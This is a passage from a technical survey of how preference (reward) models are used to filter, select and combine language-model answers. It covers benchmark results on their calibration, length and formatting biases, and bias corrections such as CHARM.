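| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

These figures give a rough idea of when filtering helps. If a filter raises quality by one standard deviation and lowers diversity by one, the fitted line predicts a gain of 0.7 points on MMLU, 3.1 on CRUX and 1.9 on MATH. If diversity falls by two standard deviations for the same rise in quality, the line predicts a loss of about one point on both MMLU and MATH, but still a gain of 1.7 on CRUX.

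The prediction is only a guide, because the experiments changed which models contributed, whereas a preference model chooses different answers for each prompt. The Vendi Score also counts every kind of difference, so a set of answers can score highly because each makes a different mistake.

Mixing models helped most when the added model was about as good as the others. In one test on MMLU, the aggregator had already combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Adding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is equally accurate on MMLU, raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding the coding model, which is about 5 points weaker, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

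One model's answers can be more useful to the aggregator than another's even when the two models are about equally accurate. Llama's and Qwen's own accuracies differed by only 0.2 points, but the aggregator scored 71.3% on MMLU with six answers from Llama and 69.0% with six from Qwen. With three answers from each, it scored 70.7%, so a developer who didn't know which model to repeat would have done well to mix them.

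### What a filter can remove

An ideal aggregator would never need a filter, because it could ignore the bad answers itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies a theorem called the data processing inequality to systems of several models. The theorem implies that a summary of some text can't contain more information about the right answer than the text itself. By the same reasoning, a selection of answers can't contain more than the full set. Filtering helps only because real aggregators use long or misleading input poorly, and because the preference model may spot weaknesses that the aggregator misses.

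The danger is that a preference model misses the same kind of weakness in every answer. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 27 February to 3 March 2028. The right answer is five, because 2028 is a leap year. A preference model that rewards clear explanations but doesn't check the calendar might give these scores:

| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 days, with a clear explanation | 2.1 |
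| B | 4 days, with a table of dates | 1.9 |
| C | 4 days, with a short explanation | 1.6 |
| D | 5 days, with a brief mention of 29 February | 0.7 |
| E | 35 days, with no explanation | −1.5 |

Top-3 selection removes the absurd answer E but also D, the only correct one. The aggregator then receives three polished answers that agree with each other, with no sign that they are wrong. If it had seen D, it might have checked whether 2028 is a leap year. The same filter could still be useful on most prompts, because the answers it removes would usually be worse than those it keeps.

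Farmanfarmaian's experiment with Qwen3-4B, described earlier, shows how much one correct candidate can matter. The full results on competition mathematics compare the aggregator's accuracy with that of a fresh attempt and that of taking the most common candidate answer:

| Correct candidates out of four | Aggregator | Fresh attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
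| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

A filter that removes the only correct candidate moves the problem from the second row to the first, where no candidate is correct. The loss is probably smaller than the 52-point gap between the rows, because the problems in the first row are harder. But the aggregator still goes from 24 points ahead of a fresh attempt to 12 points behind it. The 24-point lead wasn't statistically significant, because the aggregator did better than a fresh attempt on some problems and worse on others.

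Wrong candidates seem to lower accuracy partly by suggesting wrong answers. On the AIME problems, when all four candidates were wrong and the aggregator also failed, its answer matched one of the candidates' answers 85% of the time. A fresh attempt that failed gave one of those wrong answers only 37% of the time. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so long and distracting input may be part of the cause.

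The best argument for filtering is that bad answers can make the aggregator's output worse. In the experiments with specialised models, replacing two of the specialist's six answers with other models' answers lowered scores by up to 1 point on MMLU, 1 to 2 points on MATH and 4 to 6 on CRUX. A single deliberately misleading model can do much more damage than a weak one, and can cancel most of the benefit of combining several models. A preference model helps only if it gives the misleading answer a low score, which is hardest when the answer is well written.

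### Filtered and unfiltered sets compared

The closest comparison comes from Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RMoA*. They tested the original mixture, which passes on every answer, and the sparse mixture, in which a prompted judge keeps the best few. They also tested their own system, RMoA, which selects answers for diversity. In each test, one model wrote all the answers, playing different roles such as a mathematics teacher or a software engineer. These are simple averages over AlpacaEval 2.0, MATH, CRUX and a corrected version of MMLU:

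| Model | One answer | All answers passed on | Judge's selection | Diverse selection (RMoA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 56.6 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 48.3 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 42.6 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 79.6 |

The judge's selection helped all three small models and hurt GPT-4o. Most of its advantage with Qwen2.5-7B came from the knowledge questions in MMLU and from AlpacaEval. On MMLU, passing every answer to the aggregator lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 62.7%, and selection raised it to 72.0%. With GPT-4o, selection lowered the AlpacaEval score by 4.3 points. A stronger model may be better at using the extra answers. But the sparse mixture also stops early when its moderator decides that the answers agree, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

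The most extreme filter passes on only one answer, leaving nothing to aggregate. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared this with combining all the answers from a varied team of models on 42 tasks. Answers selected by a panel of judges won 81% of comparisons with a single Claude Opus model, while combined answers won 18%. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, but the models, tasks and judges all differ. The judging was also partly circular, because it rewarded answers that similar judges had already chosen. With fully independent judges, selection still came out ahead, but the win rates were 53–67% weaker.

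Maryanskyy and colleagues explain when a varied team is worth having with a simple formula. Let $M$ be the average quality of the team's answers, $O$ the quality that oracle selection would reach, and $B$ the quality of the best single model. A selector's skill $s$ runs from 0 for random choice to 1 for oracle selection. If the selected quality rises evenly from $M$ to $O$ as skill increases, the varied team beats the best model when

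$$s > \frac{B - M}{O - M}$$

Suppose the best model's quality is 0.70, the team's average is 0.60, and perfect selection would reach 0.85. The selector must then close at least 40% of the gap between random and perfect selection for the varied team to match the best model alone. The formula assumes that repeated answers from one model are all equally good. Best-of-N results contradict this, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of varied teams.

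Filtering should also be compared with letting one model think for longer. Tran and Kiela gave single models and several multi-model designs the same total number of reasoning tokens (roughly, words) on questions that require several facts. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. Some of the reported gains from aggregation may therefore come from extra computation.

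### Selecting for variety, or keeping the weak answers

Xie and colleagues' RMoA chooses answers that differ from one another, without using quality scores. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair of answers is. It first chooses the answer least similar to the others on average. It then compares each remaining answer with the most similar one already chosen, and adds the answer for which that similarity is lowest. It repeats this step until it has three answers.

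In the leap-year example, this rule would probably choose E and one of the four-day answers, and perhaps D. But it can easily miss D, because the text of a five-day answer may look almost the same as that of a four-day answer. It also can't detect that E is absurd.

Removing the diversity selection from RMoA and passing on every answer barely changed accuracy but raised the cost by 70%. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.9% on MATH and from 61.0% to 60.4% on CRUX, and rose from 71.8% to 72.1% on MMLU. Selecting for diversity thus mainly saves money, and RMoA's better scores come largely from its other parts, such as an agent that tracks what changed between layers.

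*ReM-MoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weak answers and labels them. After each layer, a prompted model scores every answer from 1 to 10 and explains each score. Later models see different selections of these answers. With three models per layer, one sees the best and worst answers so far, another sees the two best, and the third sees the two worst. The aggregator also sees both high- and low-scored answers, with their scores and explanations, and is told to avoid the mistakes in the weak ones.

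The results were good, especially with many layers. The models were three open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the table shows average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks:

| System | 1 layer | 3 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 59.6 | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| RMoA | 60.7 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| ReM-MoA | 62.4 | 68.9 | 74.0 |

With nine layers, giving all three models the same selection of attempts lowered ReM-MoA's accuracy by 2.5 points, so part of its advantage comes from showing them different ones. Limiting the models to the previous layer's attempts lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and removing the explanations lowered it by 1.5.

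The single-layer result is the most relevant to filtering because in every system the first layer's models see only the problem, so ReM-MoA's 2.7-point lead over the original mixture must come from what the aggregator reads and how its prompt presents it. This suggests that scores can help as labels on the answers, even when no answers are removed. However, Ping and colleagues didn't test a version that showed only the high-scored attempts, so the low-scored ones may contribute little.

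Scores can also guide how answers are combined. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) reports that using a learned quality measure to combine parts of several translations beat choosing the highest-scored translation at every pool size from 5 to 200.

Another option is to make the candidates more varied. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) observe that a model answering several times in parallel often repeats itself, because it was not trained to produce answers for aggregation. They reward the model when at least one of its attempts is correct, which encourages it to try different approaches. They reward the aggregator when its single final answer is correct.

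## What does a preference score show about the quality of an answer?

Given two answers to the same prompt, people would probably prefer the one with the higher preference score. Best-of-N, routing and filtering go further and treat a higher score as a sign of a better answer. But the preferred answer can still be wrong, and the same score can mean different things on different prompts.

### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

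Adding the same amount to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. The amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. If $s(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the comparisons can't distinguish it from

$$s'(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is any amount that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a preference model gives these scores to three answers to each of two prompts:

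| What is the capital of Australia? | Score | Prove that there are infinitely many primes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, with a sentence of context | 5.2 | Complete proof | 1.8 |
| Canberra | 4.6 | Proof with a gap | 0.9 |
| Sydney | 3.4 | No real argument | −0.7 |

The model ranks the answers correctly for both prompts. But a rule that accepts every answer scoring above 3 would accept Sydney and reject the complete proof. Another model could score every answer about Australia 4 points lower and fit the training data equally well. The same rule would then reject all six answers.

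Real scores are less arbitrary than this, because one network scores every prompt and usually gives similar prompts similar offsets. Some developers also add a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, penalises $(s_w + s_l)^2$ for each training pair, which is smallest when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero. A positive score then means roughly that an answer is better than usual for its prompt. The answer may still be wrong if the prompt is hard enough that the usual answer is wrong.

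In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on comparisons of how helpful answers were, then looked at how its scores varied between prompts. They drew 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, scored them, and plotted each score against the answer's rank among the 100. If scores and ranks corresponded in the same way on every prompt, all the points would lie on one line. On most prompts they deviated a lot from that line, and by different amounts. The same score could therefore mean a high rank on one prompt and a middling rank on another. Ten prompts is a small sample, and the plot involves no human judgements, so it doesn't show which answers were good.

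Their solution is to replace an answer's score with the share of sampled answers it beats. An answer that outscores 80 of 100 samples gets 0.80, whatever the prompt. They call this "calibration", although it differs from the calibration of probabilities discussed below. With 100 samples, the estimated share is within about 0.14 of the true share with 95% confidence. The share is still a relative measure, since the best of 100 wrong answers would get a share close to 1.

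Researchers can also test scores directly across prompts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 948 chatbot answers that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one, even when the two came from different conversations. Several preference models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss did clearly worse than the WildReward model, which learned from absolute levels of satisfaction. Its training grades came from a language model that read what users wrote next in real conversations and rated their satisfaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). WildReward had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same collection of conversations and the same grading process as the test answers.

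To justify a threshold such as "accept above 3", a developer would have to collect answers with scores near 3, have people or a checker grade them, and repeat this for each kind of prompt.

### How often the score agrees with people

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, compared two preference models with the choices of people on Arena, a website where users vote between answers from different language models. One was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is publicly available. The other was Arena's own model, which is larger and was trained on more than five million human comparisons. The table shows how often each gave the higher score to the answer that the person chose, leaving out ties:

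| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The public model scored 57.3% on coding, but with only 195 pairs the margin of error is about 7 points, so it may have done barely better than guessing. Arena's model did much better, perhaps partly because it was trained on the same kind of votes. Its 74% on everyday requests may be close to the highest score possible, since people often disagree about which answer is better, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

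Averaging scores over many prompts doesn't remove all the errors. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models twice by their scores on 500 everyday requests, using a different preference model each time. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Random errors would mostly average out over 500 prompts, so at least one of the preference models probably favours some language models systematically.

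### Preferred answers and correct answers

Even a preference model that perfectly predicted people's choices would not perfectly measure correctness. Someone who can't check a calculation may choose a wrong answer because it is well explained, and the model then learns from that choice.

The benchmark by Frick and colleagues tests separately whether a model can identify the answer people preferred and whether it can identify the correct one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, scored 67.1% on human preference and 57.6% on correctness. A 32-billion-parameter preference model that the researchers trained scored 64.6% on preference and 67.3% on correctness. Choosing between the two by how well they predict human preference would favour GPT-4o, which is almost ten points worse at recognising correct answers.

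A single score also doesn't show which quality of an answer raised it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One answer correctly says in a sentence that they generate energy. The other says at length that they make proteins, which is wrong. The preference model RM-Mistral-7B scored the correct answer 1.23 and the wrong one −0.92. The order is right, but the model may have rewarded accuracy, brevity or both. If it rewarded only brevity, it would also score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

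Huo and colleagues studied what preference models represent by training simple classifiers to predict six qualities, including correctness and verbosity, from the models' internal activity. They concluded that preference models struggle to capture several qualities at once, but the detailed results are hard to interpret. On complexity, the classifiers for five models all scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that they always chose the more common label.

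### Length, formatting and confidence

A more direct test is to change an answer's style while keeping its substance the same. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One preference model gave them these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates superposition | 4.48 |
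| The same sentence, but with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Changing the one word that made the answer correct lowered its score by 0.01. Adding an irrelevant clause to the wrong answer then raised the score by 0.19, so best-of-3 would return the longer wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its 0.18 lead over the correct answer corresponds to a 54.5% chance of being preferred.

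The benchmark repeats this test on a larger scale. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in three, and the incorrect answer is in the other three. Liu and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward, a leading preference model in 2024, chose the correct answer only 46.6% of the time when the incorrect one was longer or more heavily formatted, which is worse than the 50% expected from random choice.

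Peng and colleagues ran the same benchmark on several models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each one chose the correct answer:

| Preference model | Style favours the correct answer | Same style | Style favours the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
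| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 |

As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, a model that uses length or formatting as a cue will do well when style favours the correct answer and badly when it favours the incorrect one. For Nemotron, style alone made a difference of 44 points. For WildReward it was 14 points, perhaps because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

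RM-Bench is a demanding test. In its chat category, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the longest incorrect ones average 489. Some people might prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a bare sentence, so a low score here doesn't prove that a model predicts preferences badly. But people sometimes choose the shorter or plainer answer, and *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such cases from Arena votes to test whether preference models still favour the longer or more heavily formatted one.

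Part of the cause is the training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, so preference models learn to treat length as a substitute for quality. They can also favour answers that agree with the user or include invented supporting details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds smaller cues that can affect scores, such as the number of paragraphs, bold text, and exclamation marks in phrases like "Sure!".

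Newer models don't always favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a wordy version of about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise version, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy than when it was concise. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

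All five models scored confident answers higher than hedged ones. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the direct one higher, although the hedged one would be less misleading. Best-of-N with such a model therefore tends to filter out answers that express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

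### Calibration

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.41 higher than another has a 60% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2.2 higher has a 90% chance. If the model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scored answer in about 90% of the comparisons where its predicted chance is 90%.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions with similar probabilities, find the difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

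$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \, \left| \, o_m - p_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in group $m$, $n$ is the total number, $p_m$ is the average predicted probability, and $o_m$ is the observed share of correct predictions. Suppose a test has 200 comparisons:

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Correct predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 |
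| 60% | 100 | 58 | 0.02 |

Each group has half the comparisons, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.085. The model is overconfident, mainly when it predicts a clear winner.

A model can have a low ECE and still make large errors. Suppose it predicts 80% for 50 coding pairs and 50 mathematics pairs, and gets 32 of the coding pairs and 48 of the mathematics pairs right. Its ECE is zero because it is right on 80 of the 100 pairs, yet it is overconfident about code and underconfident about mathematics. We also learn little from the average about the few highest-scoring candidates, from which best-of-N picks its winners. And if people share the preference model's bias towards long answers, its biased predictions will match their choices and be marked correct.

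Recent studies report very different calibration errors, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What the model predicted | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | The better answer in a pair | Below 0.10 |
| Peng and colleagues | The correct answer in a pair with matching styles | 0.028 (WildReward), 0.088 (ArmoRM) |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Whether an answer is good, normal or bad | 0.052 (best version) |

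RewardUQ's smaller models mostly gave probabilities close to 50% and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones. The researchers chose the training settings partly by requiring a low ECE on separate data, so other preference models may be less well calibrated.

Peng and colleagues used half of the test pairs to fit a curve that converts WildReward's score gaps into probabilities, then measured the error of 0.028 on the other half. The low error therefore applies to the fitted probabilities rather than the raw scores, and shows that the gaps are informative once someone has fitted the curve on similar data. Discarding pairs with a gap below 0.2 left about half of the pairs and raised accuracy to 87%. A system could accept the preference model's choice when the gap is large and send the other pairs to a person or a stronger model.

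The ordinal model predicts a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. Its best version also learned from labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad, which gives the grades an absolute meaning. These labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.106 to 0.052. Qwen-2.5-32B, a general language model, had an ECE of 0.267, but it isn't a Bradley-Terry preference model, so its result doesn't show how well calibrated those models are. On 100 answers that experts considered good and 100 they considered bad, the best version mostly gave the good ones grades of 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This separation makes a fixed threshold much easier to justify, at least for similar prompts.

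### Scoring unfinished solutions

Some scorers, known as process reward models, grade a solution step by step. Developers often read such a score as the probability that a language model will reach the correct answer if it continues from that step. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation. They took partial solutions by six language models, had the same model finish each one many times, and counted how often it succeeded. They then compared this rate with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open scorer of its size:

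| Language model | Right on one attempt, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Right on one attempt, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

Most of the error was overestimation. On MATH500, a set of competition problems similar to the scorer's training data, the scorer was most over-optimistic about the weakest model. On the harder AIME problems, it was over-optimistic about every model, and the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest of the four. The language model's weakness therefore explains only part of the error, and unfamiliar, difficult problems also contribute to it.

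The scorer also has no information about which language model will finish the solution, because its input is just the problem and the steps so far. A strong model might succeed from a given step 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. The scorer gives the step the same score in both cases, so the score can't be right for both models.

### Why good calibration and good ranking are different

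Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores changes the predicted probabilities but not the winner of best-of-N. A preference model can therefore be badly calibrated and still choose well, or well calibrated and choose badly:

| Preference model | Probability it gives its choice | How often it is right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but model A is the better one for choosing between two answers.

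The results of Park and colleagues show the difference in practice. They used the scorer in two ways: to choose among finished answers, and to decide how many answers to draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the number of attempts needed to get at least one correct answer with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a success rate of 0.9 requires 2 attempts and a rate of 0.2 requires 21. If the scorer predicts 0.9 when the true rate is 0.2, the system stops after 2 attempts, and the chance that either is correct is only 36%.

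With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the researchers allowed up to 64 answers per question:

| Method | Average answers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 1 | 22.6% |
| Best of 64 | 64 | 47.6% |
| Original scores set the number of answers | 1.04 | 22.8% |
| Recalibrated scores set the number of answers | 41 | 46.2% |

The system used the original scores to pick the winner in every row with selection. Using them to choose among 64 answers doubled the accuracy. But when the system also used them to decide how many answers to draw, it drew only one for almost every question because the scores were too high, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

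### Which errors matter for which use

An error in the scores can be harmless for one use and serious for another. The last column of the table refers to softmax weights like ZOOTER's:

| Error in the scores | Choosing the best answer | Accepting answers above a threshold | Weighting experts on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps are twice as large as they should be | No effect | The threshold has to be set again | Too much weight on the top expert |
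| All answers to some prompts score too high | No effect | Weak answers to those prompts pass | No effect |
| Gaps are too large on some prompts only | No effect | The same threshold is stricter on some prompts than on others | Too much weight on the top expert for those prompts |
| Long answers score too high | A weak long answer can win | Weak long answers pass | Too much weight on experts that write at length |

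For best-of-N, only errors that change the order of the answers to a prompt matter. Ordinary recalibration can't correct these errors because it converts higher scores to higher probabilities, so a long wrong answer that outscored a short correct one still ranks above it. Correcting the order requires information beyond the score, such as the answer's length or a check of its facts.

The first column assumes that each answer has its own score. Under a pairwise rule such as LLM-Blender's MaxLogits, exaggerated gaps can change which answer wins.

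Averaging over prompts creates a similar problem for weighting experts. Suppose a code model outscores a general model by 1 point on three programming prompts, but scores 5 points lower on a fourth because the preference model exaggerates gaps there. The code model gave the better answer three times out of four, but its average score is half a point lower. A router that learned from these averages would favour the general model. Replacing each score with the answer's rank, as Balashankar and colleagues do, would prevent this, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranks if it preserves their order. But a narrow win would then count as much as a decisive one.

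## Can scores fairly compare answers written by different models?

When one model writes all the candidates, most of its habits appear in every one of them. If the preference model rewards those habits, all the scores rise by about the same amount and the order barely changes. When the candidates come from different experts, a reward for one expert's manner of writing raises only that expert's scores. We can write the score of answer $y$ by expert $m$ as

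$$s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_m$$

where $b_m$ is the bonus for the expert's manner of writing and $q(x, y)$ is the score without it. Among several experts, the bonus can decide which one the system uses.

Suppose a code model's answers to programming prompts should score 0.4 points higher than a general model's, but the preference model gives every answer from the general model a bonus of 0.6. The general model then wins every time, by 0.2 points. Averaging scores over similar prompts, as ZOOTER does, wouldn't help, because the average would include the same bonus.

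### Models that score above their rating

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) looked for such bonuses in five preference models. Each scored 24 language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The study compared the average scores with the language models' Elo ratings on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), which are based on users' votes.

Language models with higher Arena ratings tended to get higher scores from all five preference models, but a few scored far above their rating. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model rated 1216 that sometimes outscored much higher-rated ones. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini was rated 1272 and GPT-4o 1285. AlpacaEval's prompted judge also overrated the small model, choosing its answers over an early GPT-4 Turbo's 72% of the time, while the Arena ratings imply about 45%.

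The over-valued models had all undergone preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. This training may have caused the over-valuation by teaching the models to produce the features that preference models reward, especially if both kinds of model learned from similar data. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test this by training language models with and without the suspected data.

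### Measuring and correcting the bonus

Elo ratings imply how often one model should beat another. If models A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, A's expected win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. The preference model implies a win rate of its own, $\hat{P}$, which is the average of $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$ over all the prompts. Zhu and colleagues measure the disagreement between the two as

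$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P, 1 - P)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the mismatch ranges from 0 to 1. If the ratings imply 64% and the preference model implies 85%, the mismatch is 0.21 / 0.64 = 0.33.

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO should beat GPT-4o-mini 42% of the time, but the preference model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a mismatch of 0.639 on this pair, which implies a win rate of about 79% for Gemma. If Gemma's answers got the same score bonus on every prompt, and the gaps in score didn't otherwise vary, that bonus would be about 1.65 points. In a router like ZOOTER with six equally good experts, a bonus of that size would raise one expert's target from 17% to 51%.

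Gemma-2-9b-it without the SimPO training had a mismatch of only 0.155 against GPT-4o-mini. This is the best evidence that preference optimisation contributes to the problem, though it comes from a single pair of related models.

To correct the scores, the researchers add an offset $\Delta$ to all of the over-valued model's scores. They choose it so that the average of $\sigma(s_A + \Delta - s_B)$ comes as close as possible to $P$. Here is an invented example with four prompts, in which the ratings imply that A should win 64% of the time:

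| Prompt | A's lead | Implied chance that A wins | A's lead with Δ = −1.35 | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Average | | 0.85 | | 0.64 |

Before the correction, a system that picks the higher-scoring answer would use A on all four prompts. After the correction, it would use B on the fourth prompt but still use A 75% of the time. This is more than the 64% in the ratings because the offset corrects the average probability, while selection depends only on which score is higher.

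CHARM uses the offset to create new training data. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini each answered 20,000 prompts, and the answer with the higher corrected score became the winner of each pair. CHARM then trained each preference model on the pairs labeled with that model's own corrected scores. The resulting model doesn't need the offset or to be told which model wrote an answer. For comparison, CHARM also trained a version on winners chosen by the uncorrected scores.

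They measured how often each version chose the correct answer on RM-Bench:

| Preference model | Mismatch | Chat, original | Chat, corrected | Average, original | Average, uncorrected training | Average, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 0.639 | 68.7 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
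| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork-Reward improved most, by 5.2 points on chat and 1.6 on average. RM-Mistral-7B's average rose just as much with the uncorrected winners as with the corrected ones, so the correction added nothing there. BTRM had little bias to correct, and its average fell by 0.3 points.

Skywork-Reward's mismatch on the original pair fell from 0.639 to 0.03. Its scores also moved closer to the ratings of two language models not used in the correction, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large. Training it directly on 55,000 Arena votes worked much worse, leaving the mismatch at 0.459 and lowering its RM-Bench average to 60.4. According to Zhu and colleagues, such datasets contain too few votes on the models that need correcting.

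The correction may also teach the preference model to penalise one model's habits. Answers with emojis won 357 comparisons and lost 150 in the uncorrected data, but won 193 and lost 313 after the correction. A preference model trained on these pairs could give lower scores to any expert that uses emojis, even where the emojis suit the request.

The experiment closest to choosing among answers used the original and corrected versions of Skywork-Reward to choose between the two models' answers to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version's choices. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen scored 72.1 before this training, 72.3 after training on the original version's choices and 74.5 after training on the corrected version's. This shows that correcting a preference model can produce better training data, but the researchers didn't measure the quality of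 the chosen answers themselves.

### Are Arena ratings a fair standard?

CHARM treats every difference from the Elo ratings as an error in the preference model. But voters also have biases towards length and style, and the correction can't remove a bias they share with the preference model. The improvement on RM-Bench is reassuring, because that benchmark rewards correct answers whatever their style.

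Li and colleagues, who tested preference models against Arena votes, also compared Arena's leaderboards with rankings of 18 language models by correctness on benchmarks. The correlations were 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for other expert questions, so Arena ratings only partly reflect correctness. Rankings based on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public preference model, agreed less with Arena's leaderboards, at 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for other expert questions. People's votes therefore contain information about the language models that this preference model's scores don't capture.

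One overall rating also hides differences between subjects. These are the places of four models on Arena's leaderboards, as Li and colleagues recorded them in 2026:

| Model | Overall | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 29 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 11 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 64 | 125 |
| Grok-4 | 100 | 121 | 68 |

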